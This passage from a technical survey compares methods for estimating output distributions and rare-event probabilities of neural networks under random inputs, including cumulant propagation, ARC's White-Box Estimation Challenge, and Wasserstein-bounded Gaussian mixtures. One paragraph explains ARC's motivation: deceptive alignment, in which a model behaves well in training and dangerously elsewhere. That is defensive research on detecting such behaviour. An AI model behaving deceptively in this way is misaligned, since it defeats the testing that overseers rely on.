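Kuang and Lin's counterexample from the first section, in which a hidden neuron takes only the values 0 and 2, works the same way. The output is always zero, but moment matching gives it a mean of 0.023α. Since the weight α can be arbitrarily large, no error bound holds for all networks, even though every formula in the calculation is exact for the Gaussian it is applied to.

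The method overestimates the mean output there. Underestimating it is worse for safety, and a small change to the network causes that error. Let X be a standard Gaussian, let the hidden neuron be 1 if X exceeds 3 (which has probability 0.00135) and 0 otherwise, and let the output be α if that neuron exceeds 0.99 and 0 otherwise. The matched Gaussian has mean 0.00135 and standard deviation 0.037, so the threshold is 27 standard deviations above the mean. The computed mean output is therefore practically zero, but the true mean is 0.00135α.

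These networks are constructed so that the Gaussian assumption fails. The assumption is much more accurate when each pre-activation sums many weakly dependent terms, which is consistent with the variance ratios near 1 that Wright and colleagues found. When it is inaccurate, a method can do better only by propagating some information about the distribution's shape beyond its mean and covariance, as cumulant methods do.

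### How fast the error shrinks

If the input covariance shrinks in proportion to λ⁻², moment matching has an error of order λ⁻⁴ (Kuang and Lin's rate from the first section), whereas linearisation generally has an error of order λ⁻². The λ⁻⁴ rate holds after every layer if the nonlinearity's first four derivatives are bounded. Both errors are measured as the largest difference between a test function's averages under the true and approximate distributions, over all functions whose first four derivatives are at most 1 in size.

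The proof for one layer expands the test function around the mean output, with ε = 1/λ:

1. The constant, linear and quadratic terms have the same average under both distributions, because the mean and covariance match.
2. The cubic term depends on the third central moment, which is zero for the matched Gaussian. The true output deviates from its mean by a Gaussian part of size ε plus a curved part of size ε². The cube of the Gaussian part averages to zero by symmetry, so the leading term that can survive is of order ε⁴.
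3. Fourth powers of the deviation bound the remainder, and these are also of order ε⁴.

Linearisation already fails at the linear term, since it misses the shift of order ε² that curvature causes in the mean.

For several layers, let Δ_k be the distance after layer k. Kuang and Lin show that

Δ_k ≤ C_k Δ_{k−1} + E_k,

where E_k is the new error from replacing the output of layer k by a Gaussian, and C_k limits how much the layer can amplify earlier errors. C_k grows with the size of the weights, and the factors multiply with depth. Without numbers for these constants, the rate is not a certificate.

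Even with known constants, the theorem would be of little use for bounding a failure probability. We could replace the jump between allowed and forbidden outputs with a smooth ramp of width w, but the ramp's fourth derivative is of order w⁻⁴, so the error bound becomes a constant times 1/(λw)⁴. Because the output varies on a scale of about 1/λ, a ramp narrow enough to distinguish two standard deviations from three makes the bound useless.

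A sine neuron shows how much slower tail probabilities can converge. Let Y = sin(X), where X has mean −π/4 and standard deviation σ, and consider the probability that Y exceeds its noise-free value by two linearised standard deviations.

| σ | True probability | Moment matching | Linearisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0328 | 0.0253 | 0.0228 |
| 0.01 | 0.0238 | 0.0230 | 0.0228 |

Reducing the noise tenfold reduces both errors by a factor of about nine. Moment matching has a somewhat smaller error than linearisation, but its error shrinks no faster here. The output has a skewness of order ε, which a Gaussian cannot reproduce.

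The theorem also excludes ReLU because of its kink. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(σx) = σf(x) for any positive σ. If the mean input is zero, shrinking the noise only rescales the problem, so any error in the computed mean is proportional to σ and falls like λ⁻¹ rather than λ⁻⁴. If the noise is small and the mean lies well away from every kink, the network is almost affine over the range of the noise, and both methods are very accurate.

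### Tests on random and Bayesian networks

Kuang and Lin also tested the method well outside the small-noise range. They defined 36 ensembles of networks with three inputs and one output, with either 5 hidden layers of 400 neurons each or 20 hidden layers of 100. The networks used the five activations, with and without residual connections, and had either random weights or weights trained on ten random data points. They drew one network from each ensemble and gave it inputs with variance 0.01, 1 and 100, for 108 cases in total. They scored each prediction by its KL divergence from the Gaussian with the sampled mean and variance, which measures errors in the two moments but not in the shape of the output distribution.

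At the largest variance, linearisation's KL divergence was a median of about 340 times that of moment matching. The ratios given earlier for sigma points were 33 for the one-parameter version of 1995 and 2,000 for the three-parameter version of 2002. For small errors, the KL divergence grows with the square of the error. If that held here, ratios of 33 and 340 would correspond to errors about 6 and 18 times as large as moment matching's.

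The linearisation figure leaves out four of the 36 ensembles because their results are infinite or undefined. These four use step functions, whose slope is zero wherever it exists, so linearisation gives their outputs zero variance. At the smallest variance, moment matching had a lower KL divergence than linearisation for each of the other 32 ensembles.

This is strong evidence that moment matching computes the mean and variance better than these competing methods, but weaker evidence that it does so for networks used in practice. A network trained on ten random data points learns very little structure, and there were only three inputs.

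A second experiment compared the exact formulas with the series of Wright and colleagues. The networks were Bayesian, with fixed inputs and random weights, and each had one hidden layer of GELU neurons. Kuang and Lin trained them on eleven standard regression data sets, using random sampling so that the weights could not adapt to errors in either formula. They measured both methods against a million random samples. On the two data sets they highlight, Parkinson's disease and concrete strength, the series improved as the number of terms rose from one to five, but the exact formulas were still more accurate. They report that the exact formulas reduced KL divergence by a factor of ten overall.

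However, the experiment doesn't test covariances between different neurons. The random weights were independent and the input was fixed, so the pre-activations of different hidden neurons were independent, with zero covariance. The methods differed only in the variances. A neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so it corresponds to ρ = 1, where the series converges most slowly. The gap would probably be smaller for pairs of weakly correlated neurons.

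Moment matching's speed advantage over sampling is also smaller than it first appears. On the residual GELU networks with 400 neurons per layer, moment matching took 88 milliseconds and 65,536 quasi-random samples took 1.79 seconds. With 100 neurons per layer, the times were 24 and 878 milliseconds. If sampling time is proportional to the number of samples, about 3,200 samples would take as long as moment matching on the wider networks. That many ordinary random samples would estimate the mean output to within about 1.8 per cent of the output's standard deviation.

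Kuang and Lin argue that the advantage grows with input dimension because sampling scales exponentially with it. But when ordinary random sampling is used to estimate a mean, the error depends only on the output's variance and the number of samples, and it is easy to measure from the spread of the samples.

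## Tracking higher cumulants

Cumulants keep some of the information about a distribution's shape that moment matching discards. They are an infinite sequence of statistics that starts with the mean and the covariance. All later cumulants are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) built an algorithm that carries cumulants through a network up to any chosen order.

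### Skewness and the tail

The third cumulant of three variables is the average product of their deviations from their means:

κ(U₁, U₂, U₃) = E[(U₁ − m₁)(U₂ − m₂)(U₃ − m₃)].

If all three are the same variable, dividing this by the cube of its standard deviation gives the skewness γ, which is usually positive when the upper tail is the longer one. The fourth cumulant is the average product of four deviations, minus the part that the covariances C already account for:

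κ(U₁, U₂, U₃, U₄) = E[(U₁ − m₁)(U₂ − m₂)(U₃ − m₃)(U₄ − m₄)] − C₁₂C₃₄ − C₁₃C₂₄ − C₁₄C₂₃.

The average of a product is a sum over all the ways of dividing its factors into groups, where each way contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. This rule defines the cumulants one order at a time.

A joint cumulant is zero if some of its variables are independent of the others, so the cumulants of independent variables add when we add the variables. For a sum of n independent variables with the same distribution, the skewness therefore shrinks like 1/√n, and the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance shrinks like 1/n. If the neurons in a wide layer are only weakly dependent, the first few cumulants should describe the next pre-activations well.

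In the running example, let A and B be the hidden neurons ReLU(X) and ReLU(−X). The third cumulant of the output A + B is

κ(A, A, A) + 3κ(A, A, B) + 3κ(A, B, B) + κ(B, B, B) = 0.3789 + 3 × 0.0352 − 3 × 0.0666 + 0.0736 = 0.358.

The output's standard deviation is 0.799, which makes the skewness 0.70. A one-term Edgeworth correction uses the skewness to adjust the Gaussian tail. For a threshold z standard deviations above the mean, it gives

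P ≈ 1 − Φ(z) + (γ/6)(z² − 1)φ(z).

The forbidden threshold of 3 is at z = 2.29. The Gaussian estimate of P(Y > 3) is 0.0109, about half the true value of 0.0228. The correction adds 0.0143, which raises the estimate to 0.0252, 11 per cent too high. Including the next Edgeworth terms, which use the fourth cumulant and the square of the skewness, gives 0.0212.

The correction works less well further into the tail. At a threshold of 5, it raises the estimate from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is only a third of the true probability. The formula can also give a negative probability. For example, it gives −0.003 for the probability that Y is more than three standard deviations below its mean.

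Exact higher moments can also tighten a certificate. The average of (Y − 0.867)⁴ is 2.04, and its value is at least 20.7 whenever Y exceeds 3, so P(Y > 3) is at most 2.04/20.7 = 0.099, compared with 0.160 from Cantelli's inequality. But this bound needs exact moments, and even with a single hidden layer of n neurons, the fourth moment of the output is a sum of about n⁴ joint moments. These depend on the probability that four neurons are active at once, which has no general closed form.

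### Through the weights and the activations

The algorithm has a maximum order K. For a standard Gaussian input, the covariance matrix is the identity and every other cumulant is zero. From there the algorithm alternates between two kinds of step.

At a weight layer, the weight matrix A acts on every index of a cumulant. For the third order,

κ(y_i, y_j, y_k) = Σ_{p,q,r} A_ip A_jq A_kr κ(x_p, x_q, x_r).

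Applying A to every index of a cumulant tensor gives the exact cumulant after a linear map, which extends the AΣAᵀ rule for covariances. Applying A to one index at a time takes on the order of n⁴ multiplications for the third cumulant and n^(K+1) for order K.

At an activation layer, the algorithm expands each neuron's activation h in Hermite polynomials, using a Gaussian with that neuron's own mean m and standard deviation s. The coefficients are the derivatives of the Gaussian mean output M that appeared in the covariance series of Wright and colleagues. Each cumulant of the outputs is then a sum of products. Every product combines one coefficient per output neuron with cumulants of the pre-activations that link all those neurons together. If we keep only second-order cumulants, the result is that series again. The third cumulant κ₃ of a neuron first appears in its mean output:

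E[h(U)] ≈ M + (κ₃/6) M‴.

For ReLU, M‴ is −(m/s)φ(m/s)/s². For a step function, the same rule gives the Edgeworth tail formula above.

Including the third cumulant raises the estimated mean of the extra neuron from the previous section, W = ReLU(Y − 3), from 0.0030 to 0.0091, close to the true 0.0085.

In practice the sum must be truncated, and Wu and colleagues found that doing this naively ruins the method. In a wide network with random weights and width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so terms with higher powers of it are negligible. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as n grows, so truncating the series in that case leaves an error that remains however wide the network is.

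The algorithm therefore treats repeated neurons separately. To get the variance of h(U), it expands h(U)² directly. The Gaussian average of h(U)² is a one-dimensional integral, which has an exact formula for ReLU. The same approach at higher orders produces "power cumulants", which are cumulants of powers of the activations, and the algorithm converts these into ordinary cumulants.

For K = 2, this gives the exact Gaussian variances but keeps only the first term of the series for the covariance between different neurons. In the running example, this gave an output variance of 0.553 instead of 0.639. According to Wu and colleagues, the missing terms matter little in wide random networks, so the exact covariances of Kuang and Lin would hardly improve the mean there.

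The algorithm needs a second adjustment when K is odd. With K = 1, it would otherwise track only means, but the mean after a ReLU also depends on the variance. The algorithm therefore also tracks the sum of the variances in the layer and treats it as spread evenly over the neurons. For K = 3, the extra number is the sum of κ(x_i, x_i, x_j, x_j) over all pairs of neurons. A single total can be enough because each pre-activation in the next layer is a randomly weighted sum of all the neurons' outputs.

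When Wu and colleagues removed both adjustments from networks with four hidden layers, the error stopped falling as the width grew, and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

### The factorised form

A third cumulant has n³ entries, or 16.8 million at width 256 and 1.07 billion at width 1,024. The factorised algorithm avoids storing them. *Everything we tried*, by contest participant 504aldo, explains plainly how it works for K = 3. Each ReLU layer introduces some non-Gaussianity, and a few matrices with at most n² entries each can describe that contribution. Later weight layers multiply these matrices instead of the full cumulant. The third cumulant at any layer is the sum of the contributions from all earlier layers.

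Factorising reduces the time from order n^(K+1) to n^K without changing the output. However, each layer adds a contribution that all later layers must also process, so the time grows with the square of the depth. For K = 3 and L hidden ReLU layers, the leading terms in Wu and colleagues' operation counts are 7n⁴L/3 for the basic version and 30n³L² for the factorised one. Based on these terms, factorising saves work only if the width is more than about 13 times the depth.

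They also tested an "augmented" version, which tracks more than a single number from the cumulant of order K + 1. It is more accurate but takes more computation.

### What the theorems prove

The two main theorems assume a standard Gaussian input and a network of width n with a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activations, no biases and independent random weights of variance 2/n. The error tolerance ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

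Under these conditions, the basic algorithm estimates the mean of each output with a squared error of order ε², averaged over the random weights. This takes time of order n²/ε², the same as Monte Carlo sampling. If ε² is also at most of order 1/n², the factorised algorithm reaches the same error in time of order n/ε², a factor of n faster.

The running times follow from the choice of K. Tracking cumulants to order K gives a mean squared error of order n^(−K), so the algorithm picks the smallest K for which n^(−K) is at most ε². Then n^(K−1) is less than 1/ε², so the basic algorithm's n^(K+1) steps are fewer than n²/ε², and the factorised algorithm's n^K steps are fewer than n/ε². The factorised bound needs the extra condition on ε because factorising saves no time below K = 3. At K = 2 the time is n³, which is within n/ε² only if ε² is at most 1/n².

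The proof doesn't cover ReLU, though Wu and colleagues expect that it can be extended. It also doesn't cover a network of fixed width as ε goes to zero, where tracking more cumulants may never reach the required accuracy. For growing depth, they only conjecture that the mean squared error relative to the output variance is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. Sampling error doesn't depend on depth in this way.

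The theorems bound an average over random weights. A particular network could exceed that bound, so the theorems would not certify it even if their constants were known.

### Tests on random networks

Wu and colleagues compared the algorithm with sampling on random ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths up to 256. They averaged the errors over five draws of the weights and used about 17 billion samples as the reference. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorised versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

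Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by only a factor of 1 to 10. GELU and tanh networks gave similar results to ReLU networks.

The algorithm did poorly on narrow networks, and a higher K could make it worse, as we would expect of a correction that relies on the higher cumulants being small. The gains also look smaller in running time than in operation count. The program spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which it runs inefficiently, so it often took longer than sampling to reach the same accuracy, although it was still faster with two hidden layers.

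### Rare events

If we estimate an event's probability p by its frequency in N samples, the relative error is typically about 1/√(Np). When p is 1/(100N), this error is about 1,000 per cent, so answering zero without running the network is more accurate, with a relative error of 100 per cent.

To test such cases, Wu and colleagues took networks with four hidden layers of width 256 and replaced the ReLU in the last hidden layer with a function that is 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The mean output is then the probability of exceeding 3, as in the running example. Factorised propagation with K = 3 took about as much computation as N = 5,695 samples, which makes 1/N 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Its relative error was below 30 per cent for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, and it remained more accurate than every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

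Two of the alternatives help explain why cumulant propagation worked. The first estimated the mean and variance at the threshold from samples and assumed a Gaussian tail. The second also estimated the third cumulant from samples and applied the same correction as cumulant propagation. For probabilities below 1/N, the second was more accurate than the first, so skewness matters for these tails. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than both, so it must have estimated the third cumulant more accurately than sampling did. At the lowest probabilities, none of the methods was much better than answering zero.

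### Why trained networks are harder

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in rare events because of a concern about advanced AI systems. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* discusses "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well throughout training but would behave dangerously in some situation that never arose in training. Ordinary test runs would not reveal this, no matter how many were done. A "mechanistic" estimate, ARC's term for one derived from the model's weights, might reveal it, and training could then directly reduce the estimated probability of dangerous behaviour.

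In a first attempt at such training, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using the gradient of a K = 2 estimate of the average squared difference between their outputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on random samples. One likely reason is that the estimate's error is systematic, while sampling errors vary from step to step and partly cancel.

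ARC acknowledges that the method relies on random weights. Training can create particular higher-order dependencies that matter far more than expected for their order, so the algorithm would need guidance about which ones to track. ARC hopes to update this guidance at each training step, but has not yet shown how.

Kuang and Lin's network from the first section always outputs zero, but adding the third and fourth cumulants lowers its estimated mean output only from 0.023α to 0.014α. The whole reduction comes from the fourth cumulant, because the hidden neuron has a symmetric distribution and its third cumulant is therefore zero.

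ARC's broader conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", is that some mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling. For trained networks, the estimator may also use the training history. A stronger version held that some estimator can always do strictly better. The squared error of sampling with N samples is proportional to 1/N, so its sum over all N is infinite, whereas the conjectured estimator's would be finite. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample found by an internal OpenAI model in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, and say that the stronger version is very likely false. The weaker principle remains open.

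### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In June 2026, ARC invited others to improve on its algorithms. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) sets the task of estimating the mean output of a random ReLU network from its weights. Entrants to the contest, which AIcrowd hosts, must estimate the mean of every neuron after its ReLU, but only the last layer counts toward the ranking. An entry's score is its mean squared error against a very large sample, multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget it used, and lower scores are better. The fraction has a minimum value so that an inaccurate method can't win by using very little compute. The rules allow any method, including sampling.

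The organisers raised the depth from 8 to 32 layers for Phase 1 and kept the width at 256 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The budget covered about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The best methods tended to be variations on sampling (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026). To give cumulant methods a better chance, the organisers changed the networks to 1,024 neurons by 16 layers for Phase 2, with a budget that again covers about 65,000 runs. If the conjectured error of (L/n)^K is right, this change reduces the error by a factor of 512 at K = 3.

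Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and a participant wrote in a forum post that the winners would be announced on 15 November. The official ranking depends on a private test with new networks, so the scores below, which are self-reported and come from public networks, don't determine who won.

#### Phase 1: sampling and its variants

skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used a close relative of sigma points. The output of a ReLU network without biases scales with the length of the input, and for a standard Gaussian that length is independent of the direction, so the mean output is the average length times the average output over all directions. The first factor has an exact formula. For the second, the entry runs a fixed set of directions instead of random ones.

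jamesrahenry's *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026) describes the set, which a second participant, konstantin_baltsat, arrived at independently. It contains 66,048 directions: the axes of 129 different coordinate systems in 256 dimensions, each in both senses. One coordinate system alone would give the 2n-point cubature rule from the sigma-point section, which is exact for polynomials up to degree three. The full set is exact up to degree five. A ReLU network is not a polynomial, so the result is still an estimate. skye_nygaard's score was 4.2 times better than that of a Monte Carlo reference.

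Moment propagation was more useful in Phase 1 as an aid to sampling. Team SOX used a low-compute Gaussian pass to find neurons whose mean lay more than three standard deviations from the kink, treated them as always off or always on, and used samples for the rest. Another participant, hyojun_kwon, sampled the network but corrected the average with an analytic estimate of the means at layer 6, which reduced the variance by a factor of 2.39.

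Used alone, cumulant methods failed at this depth. hyojun_kwon found that the gain from ARC's third-order program fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. With these random weights, later layers neither damp nor amplify an error in the mean, so the errors from all 32 layers accumulate. A participant called pscamillo reported that multiplying the K = 2 result by 0.992 did as well as full third-order propagation with a five-hundredth of the computation, but nobody has derived the 0.992 factor from theory.

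An Edgeworth correction at the last layer reduced the error about tenfold when the cumulants were accurate and the third-cumulant term for ReLU had the right sign. Several participants concluded that these corrections make the estimate worse, but some of them had the wrong sign in that term. Adding cumulants up to the fourth order improved the estimate, and adding higher ones made it worse.

In its *Phase 1 write-up*, a team that tried to stabilise cumulant propagation with fitted corrections reports an error about 24 times that of skye_nygaard's entry. Another *Phase 1 write-up* (2026) describes a hybrid that samples the first 31 layers and treats the last analytically, with skewness and kurtosis corrections. According to jamesrahenry, it scored worse than plain unbiased samplers. The leaders, whose errors were roughly a hundred times smaller than skye_nygaard's, published nothing.

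#### Phase 2: cumulants overtake sampling

On the wider networks, 504aldo ranked about tenth on 10 September with factorised third-order propagation. The published algorithm, unchanged, would have taken 3.7 times the budget. 504aldo cut this to a quarter of the budget, partly by compressing the contributions of earlier layers. After a contribution has passed through more than four layers, 384 of the 1,024 possible directions are enough to represent it, and after more than seven, 224 are enough. Compressing further sharply increased the error, and leaving out even one layer's contribution roughly quadrupled it.

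Adding the third cumulant reduced the mean squared error 88-fold compared with ARC's covariance propagation. An approximate fourth cumulant, which uses one fitted constant per layer, then halved the error. 504aldo estimates that pure sampling would score about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than 200 times worse than this entry. (A language model, Claude, wrote all the entry's code under 504aldo's direction.)

Adding samples helped only a little without the third cumulant. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a blend of three parts covariance propagation to one part sampling. The blend's score was 25 per cent better than the paper's baseline but more than 50 times worse than 504aldo's.

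| Phase and network | Entry | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 256 wide, 32 deep | skye_nygaard, spherical cubature | 2.42 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 | Team SOX, sampling guided by moments | 2.18 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 | Cumulant propagation with fitted corrections | 5.89 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.97 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2: 1,024 wide, 16 deep | ARC's covariance propagation | 3.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.93 × 10⁻⁷ |
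| 2 | 504aldo, third cumulant and approximate fourth | 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.40 × 10⁻⁹ |

The leader on 10 September, marius_binner, had a mean squared error of 1.71 × 10⁻⁸ and used 15.8 per cent of the budget, for a score of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. The method was unpublished then. 504aldo infers from the low error that the method must use more of the fourth cumulant than one constant per layer can capture, and guesses that it doesn't store a separate contribution for each layer.

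## Gaussian mixtures with a proven Wasserstein error

A Gaussian mixture describes a non-Gaussian distribution as a weighted sum of Gaussians, each with its own mean and covariance, instead of correcting a single Gaussian with cumulants. Some mixture methods also compute a proven upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the mixture and the true output distribution.

### Splitting and merging

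A single Gaussian is symmetric, with one peak and thin tails, so it can't represent a distribution that a ReLU has cut off or folded over. This is why the Gaussian with the exact output moments gave only 0.0109 for P(Y > 3) in the running example. But the fold distorts a narrow Gaussian only a little, because most of it lies on one side of the kink.

We can replace the input N(1, 1) with a mixture of three Gaussians of standard deviation 0.5, centred at −0.5, 1 and 2.5, with weights 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Each component has variance 0.25 and the spread of the centres adds 0.75, so the mixture still has mean 1 and variance 1. Linearising the network separately at each centre gives the outputs N(0.5, 0.25), N(1, 0.25) and N(2.5, 0.25) with the same weights. This output mixture has mean 1.167, variance 0.639 and P(Y > 3) = 0.0265. The tail estimate is now 16 per cent too high, whereas before it was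 half the true value. The mean and variance match the true values partly by luck, because the linearisation error happens to cancel the error from splitting the input. Using exact moments for each component would give a mean of 1.186.

Splitting multiplies the number of components. Ten rounds of three-way splits turn one Gaussian into 59,049, so a practical method also has to merge. Two components with relative weights a and 1 − a become one Gaussian with the same overall mean and covariance:

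mean = a m₁ + (1 − a) m₂,

covariance = a Σ₁ + (1 − a) Σ₂ + a(1 − a)(m₁ − m₂)(m₁ − m₂)ᵀ.

Merging the two lower outputs of the example gives N(0.9, 0.29) with weight 5/6 and leaves the tail estimate at 0.0265. Merging all three gives a single Gaussian again, with a tail estimate of 0.0109. The choice of which components to split and which to merge therefore matters a great deal, and it requires a measure of the error.

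### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance, which earlier helped to compare linearisation with DVIA, measures the least movement of probability mass that turns one distribution P into another distribution Q. A plan for moving the mass is called a coupling, a joint distribution of two variables Y and Z in which Y alone follows P and Z alone follows Q. The general definition is

W_p(P, Q) = the minimum over all couplings of (E‖Y − Z‖ᵖ)^(1/p).

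W₁ is the average distance moved, and W₂ is the root-mean-square distance. W₂ is never smaller than W₁. The means of P and Q differ by at most W₁, and in one dimension their standard deviations differ by at most W₂.

In the running example, we can couple the true output |X| with the linearised output X by using the same draw of X for both. They differ only when X is negative, and the average difference is 0.167. No coupling gives a smaller average difference, because the two means also differ by 0.167, so W₁ is exactly 0.167. The same calculation for the three narrow components gives 0.083 for the one centred at −0.5, 0.008 for the one at 1, and practically zero for the one at 2.5. Their probability-weighted sum is 0.020. The component at −0.5 contributes 0.014 of that, so it is the one to split next.

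Monchot, Coquelin and colleagues (2023), in *Input uncertainty propagation through trained neural networks*, use a Wasserstein criterion to control the splitting in an algorithm of this kind. As in our problem, their networks are already trained and only the input is uncertain. They don't assume that the output or any intermediate layer is Gaussian. They prove that the estimated output distribution converges to the true one, and they report very accurate output densities on a wide range of data sets and networks, with a reasonable amount of computation compared with Monte Carlo sampling. But certifying a particular network also requires a value for the distance that remains between the estimated and true distributions at the number of components actually used.

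### Adding up the errors layer by layer

Two properties of the Wasserstein distance make it possible to prove an error bound. The first is the triangle inequality, W(P, R) ≤ W(P, Q) + W(Q, R). The second is that if a function f has a Lipschitz constant of at most Λ, applying it to P and Q gives output distributions at most Λ W(P, Q) apart. This follows from applying f to both variables of the optimal coupling of P and Q.

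In the running example, the three-component mixture is at a W₁ distance of about 0.078 from the true input distribution, since no finite mixture of narrower Gaussians reproduces N(1, 1) exactly. The function |x| has Λ = 1, so this error contributes at most 0.078 at the output. Linearising the components adds at most 0.020. The mixture's output is therefore within 0.098 of the true output distribution. The actual distance, calculated directly, is 0.083.

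For a deep network, let w_k be a bound on the distance after layer k, Λ_k the layer's largest stretch factor and e_k the new error from approximating its output. Then

w_k = Λ_k w_{k−1} + e_k.

Kuang and Lin's recursion for moment matching has the same form, but nobody has worked out its constants. Here, Λ_k is at most the largest stretch factor of the weight matrix, as in the concentration bound. The distances also apply to whole vectors of neurons, so they include errors in how neurons vary together. Akgül and colleagues' bound failed because it left out those errors.

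The error bound can grow quickly with depth if the layers have stretch factors above 1. If ten layers each add an error of 0.001, the final bound is about 1.02 when every stretch factor is 2, but stays below 0.002 when every factor is 0.5.

### Discretising each layer

The remaining difficulty is computing e_k, the distance between a layer's true output and the Gaussian fitted to it. We could compute it by hand for a single neuron, but there is no formula for a layer of many correlated neurons. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2024), in *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, avoid this problem by replacing the distribution before each nonlinearity with a finite set of weighted points. The nonlinearity can be applied exactly to each point, so the only new error at this step comes from the choice of points.

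That error is easy to calculate. Given the points c₁, …, c_N, each possible value moves to its nearest point, and the weight of c_i is the probability of the cell R_i of values nearest to it. No other plan moves the mass less, so

W₂² = Σ_i E[‖Z − c_i‖² if Z lies in R_i, and 0 otherwise].

If each value of a standard Gaussian is moved to the nearest of a finite set of points, the 2-Wasserstein distance between the original and the resulting distribution has a closed form in the normal density φ and distribution function Φ. The best two points are ±0.798, which give a distance of √(1 − 2/π) = 0.603. The distance falls to 0.151 with the best 10 points and to about 0.016 with the best 100. For a Gaussian in several dimensions, Adams and colleagues place the points on a grid aligned with the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Each axis then contributes its eigenvalue times the squared one-dimensional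 distance, and the squared distance is the sum of these contributions.

Adams and colleagues apply this to networks with a fixed input and random Gaussian weights, as in a Bayesian network. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. The random weights and biases of a layer act on each point and turn it into a Gaussian, so a set of points becomes a mixture.
2. A compression step merges the mixture down to a chosen number of components.
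3. The method replaces each remaining component by its own grid of points.
4. The nonlinearity acts on the points.

Combining the bounds on each step's W₂ error through the layers gives an error bound for the whole network. Adams and colleagues prove that using more points and components can make this bound as small as desired.

The merging step can make the bound loose. The exact distance between two mixtures has no closed form, so the method uses an upper bound computed only over transport plans that match whole components to whole components. In the running example, this bound is 0.186 for merging the two lower outputs. The actual W₂ distance between the mixtures before and after merging is only about 0.01, because the two components overlap so much that their sum is already nearly Gaussian.

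They tested fully connected and convolutional networks on regression tasks and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. In one illustration, a mixture of ten components approximates a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons. They report that fairly small mixtures were usually accurate when checked by sampling, but that reaching a small proven error takes more computation for deeper networks.

#### What changes when only the input is random

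Adams and colleagues note that their framework includes networks with random inputs, and that a fixed weight is a random one with zero variance. Our problem has only fixed weights, which changes the method considerably because each layer then maps a point to another point, not to a Gaussian. After the input is discretised once, no mixture remains, and each point passes through the network as an ordinary input. Later layers add no new error, so the bound becomes Λ times the discretisation error of the input, where Λ is the stretch factor of the whole network.

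Like sigma points, the result is a set of chosen, weighted inputs, but it comes with a proven error bound. In the running example, 100 points guarantee an output distribution within a W₂ distance of 0.016 of the true one. The guarantee also holds for the sine and tent functions, for which sigma points gave misleading results, because a function that rises steeply between the points has a large Λ, which increases the error bound.

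In high dimensions, reducing the error takes too many points. For a digit of 784 pixels with independent noise of standard deviation σ, a single point at the mean has a W₂ distance of 28σ. Using two values for each of ten pixels takes 1,024 points and reduces the distance only to 27.9σ. A better arrangement than a grid would help little, because in n dimensions the best possible distance for N points shrinks only like N^(−1/n), so halving the error in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as many points.

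If each step adds fresh Gaussian noise, the result is again a Gaussian mixture, because the noise turns each point into a Gaussian. *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (2025) treats this case. It approximates one reference distribution by a Gaussian mixture and constructs a set around that mixture that provably contains every possible distribution after the step, even when the input and noise distributions are uncertain.

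### Using the network's slope in each cell

A single factor Λ for the whole network is wasteful if the network is steep in only a few places. Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, therefore use separate constants for each cell. For every input x in cell R_k, they find α_k and β_k such that

‖f(x) − f(c_k)‖² ≤ α_k ‖x − c_k‖² + β_k.

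If cell k has probability p_k and contributes D_k to the squared discretisation error of the input, the output satisfies

W₂² ≤ Σ_k (α_k D_k + β_k p_k).

In practice, one of the two constants is set to zero. A limit on the slope uses α_k, and a limit on the total change uses β_k. The second is better in an unlikely cell where the function is steep but bounded. The function need not be smooth and may have jumps, as long as it is well behaved between them. The constants come from linear functions that provably enclose the network, which the next section covers.

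The output of the extra neuron W = ReLU(Y − 3) is constant in every cell between −3 and 3, so those cells contribute no error. With 100 points, this lowers the bound on W₂ from 0.016 to about 0.006. The weighted average of W over the points is therefore within about 0.006 of the true mean, 0.0085. This certificate is crude, but moment matching estimated the same mean as 0.0030 and provided no certificate.

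Placing the points well also tightens the error bound. Figueiredo and colleagues compared optimised and evenly spaced points for linear functions with clipped outputs. With 1,000 points, the bound was 0.0087 for optimised points and 0.0169 for evenly spaced points in one dimension, and 0.211 and 0.616 respectively in four dimensions.

#### Repeated steps

The method also handles a function applied over and over, like the layers of a deep network. After the first step, the distribution is known only to within some distance θ. If the next discretisation adds θ_d, the new bound is

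W₂² ≤ α_max(θ + θ_d)² + Σ_k β_k p_k,

where α_max is the largest α_k. The inequality that defines α_k and β_k must now hold for every x and not just in one cell, because an error in the earlier steps may have left mass anywhere.

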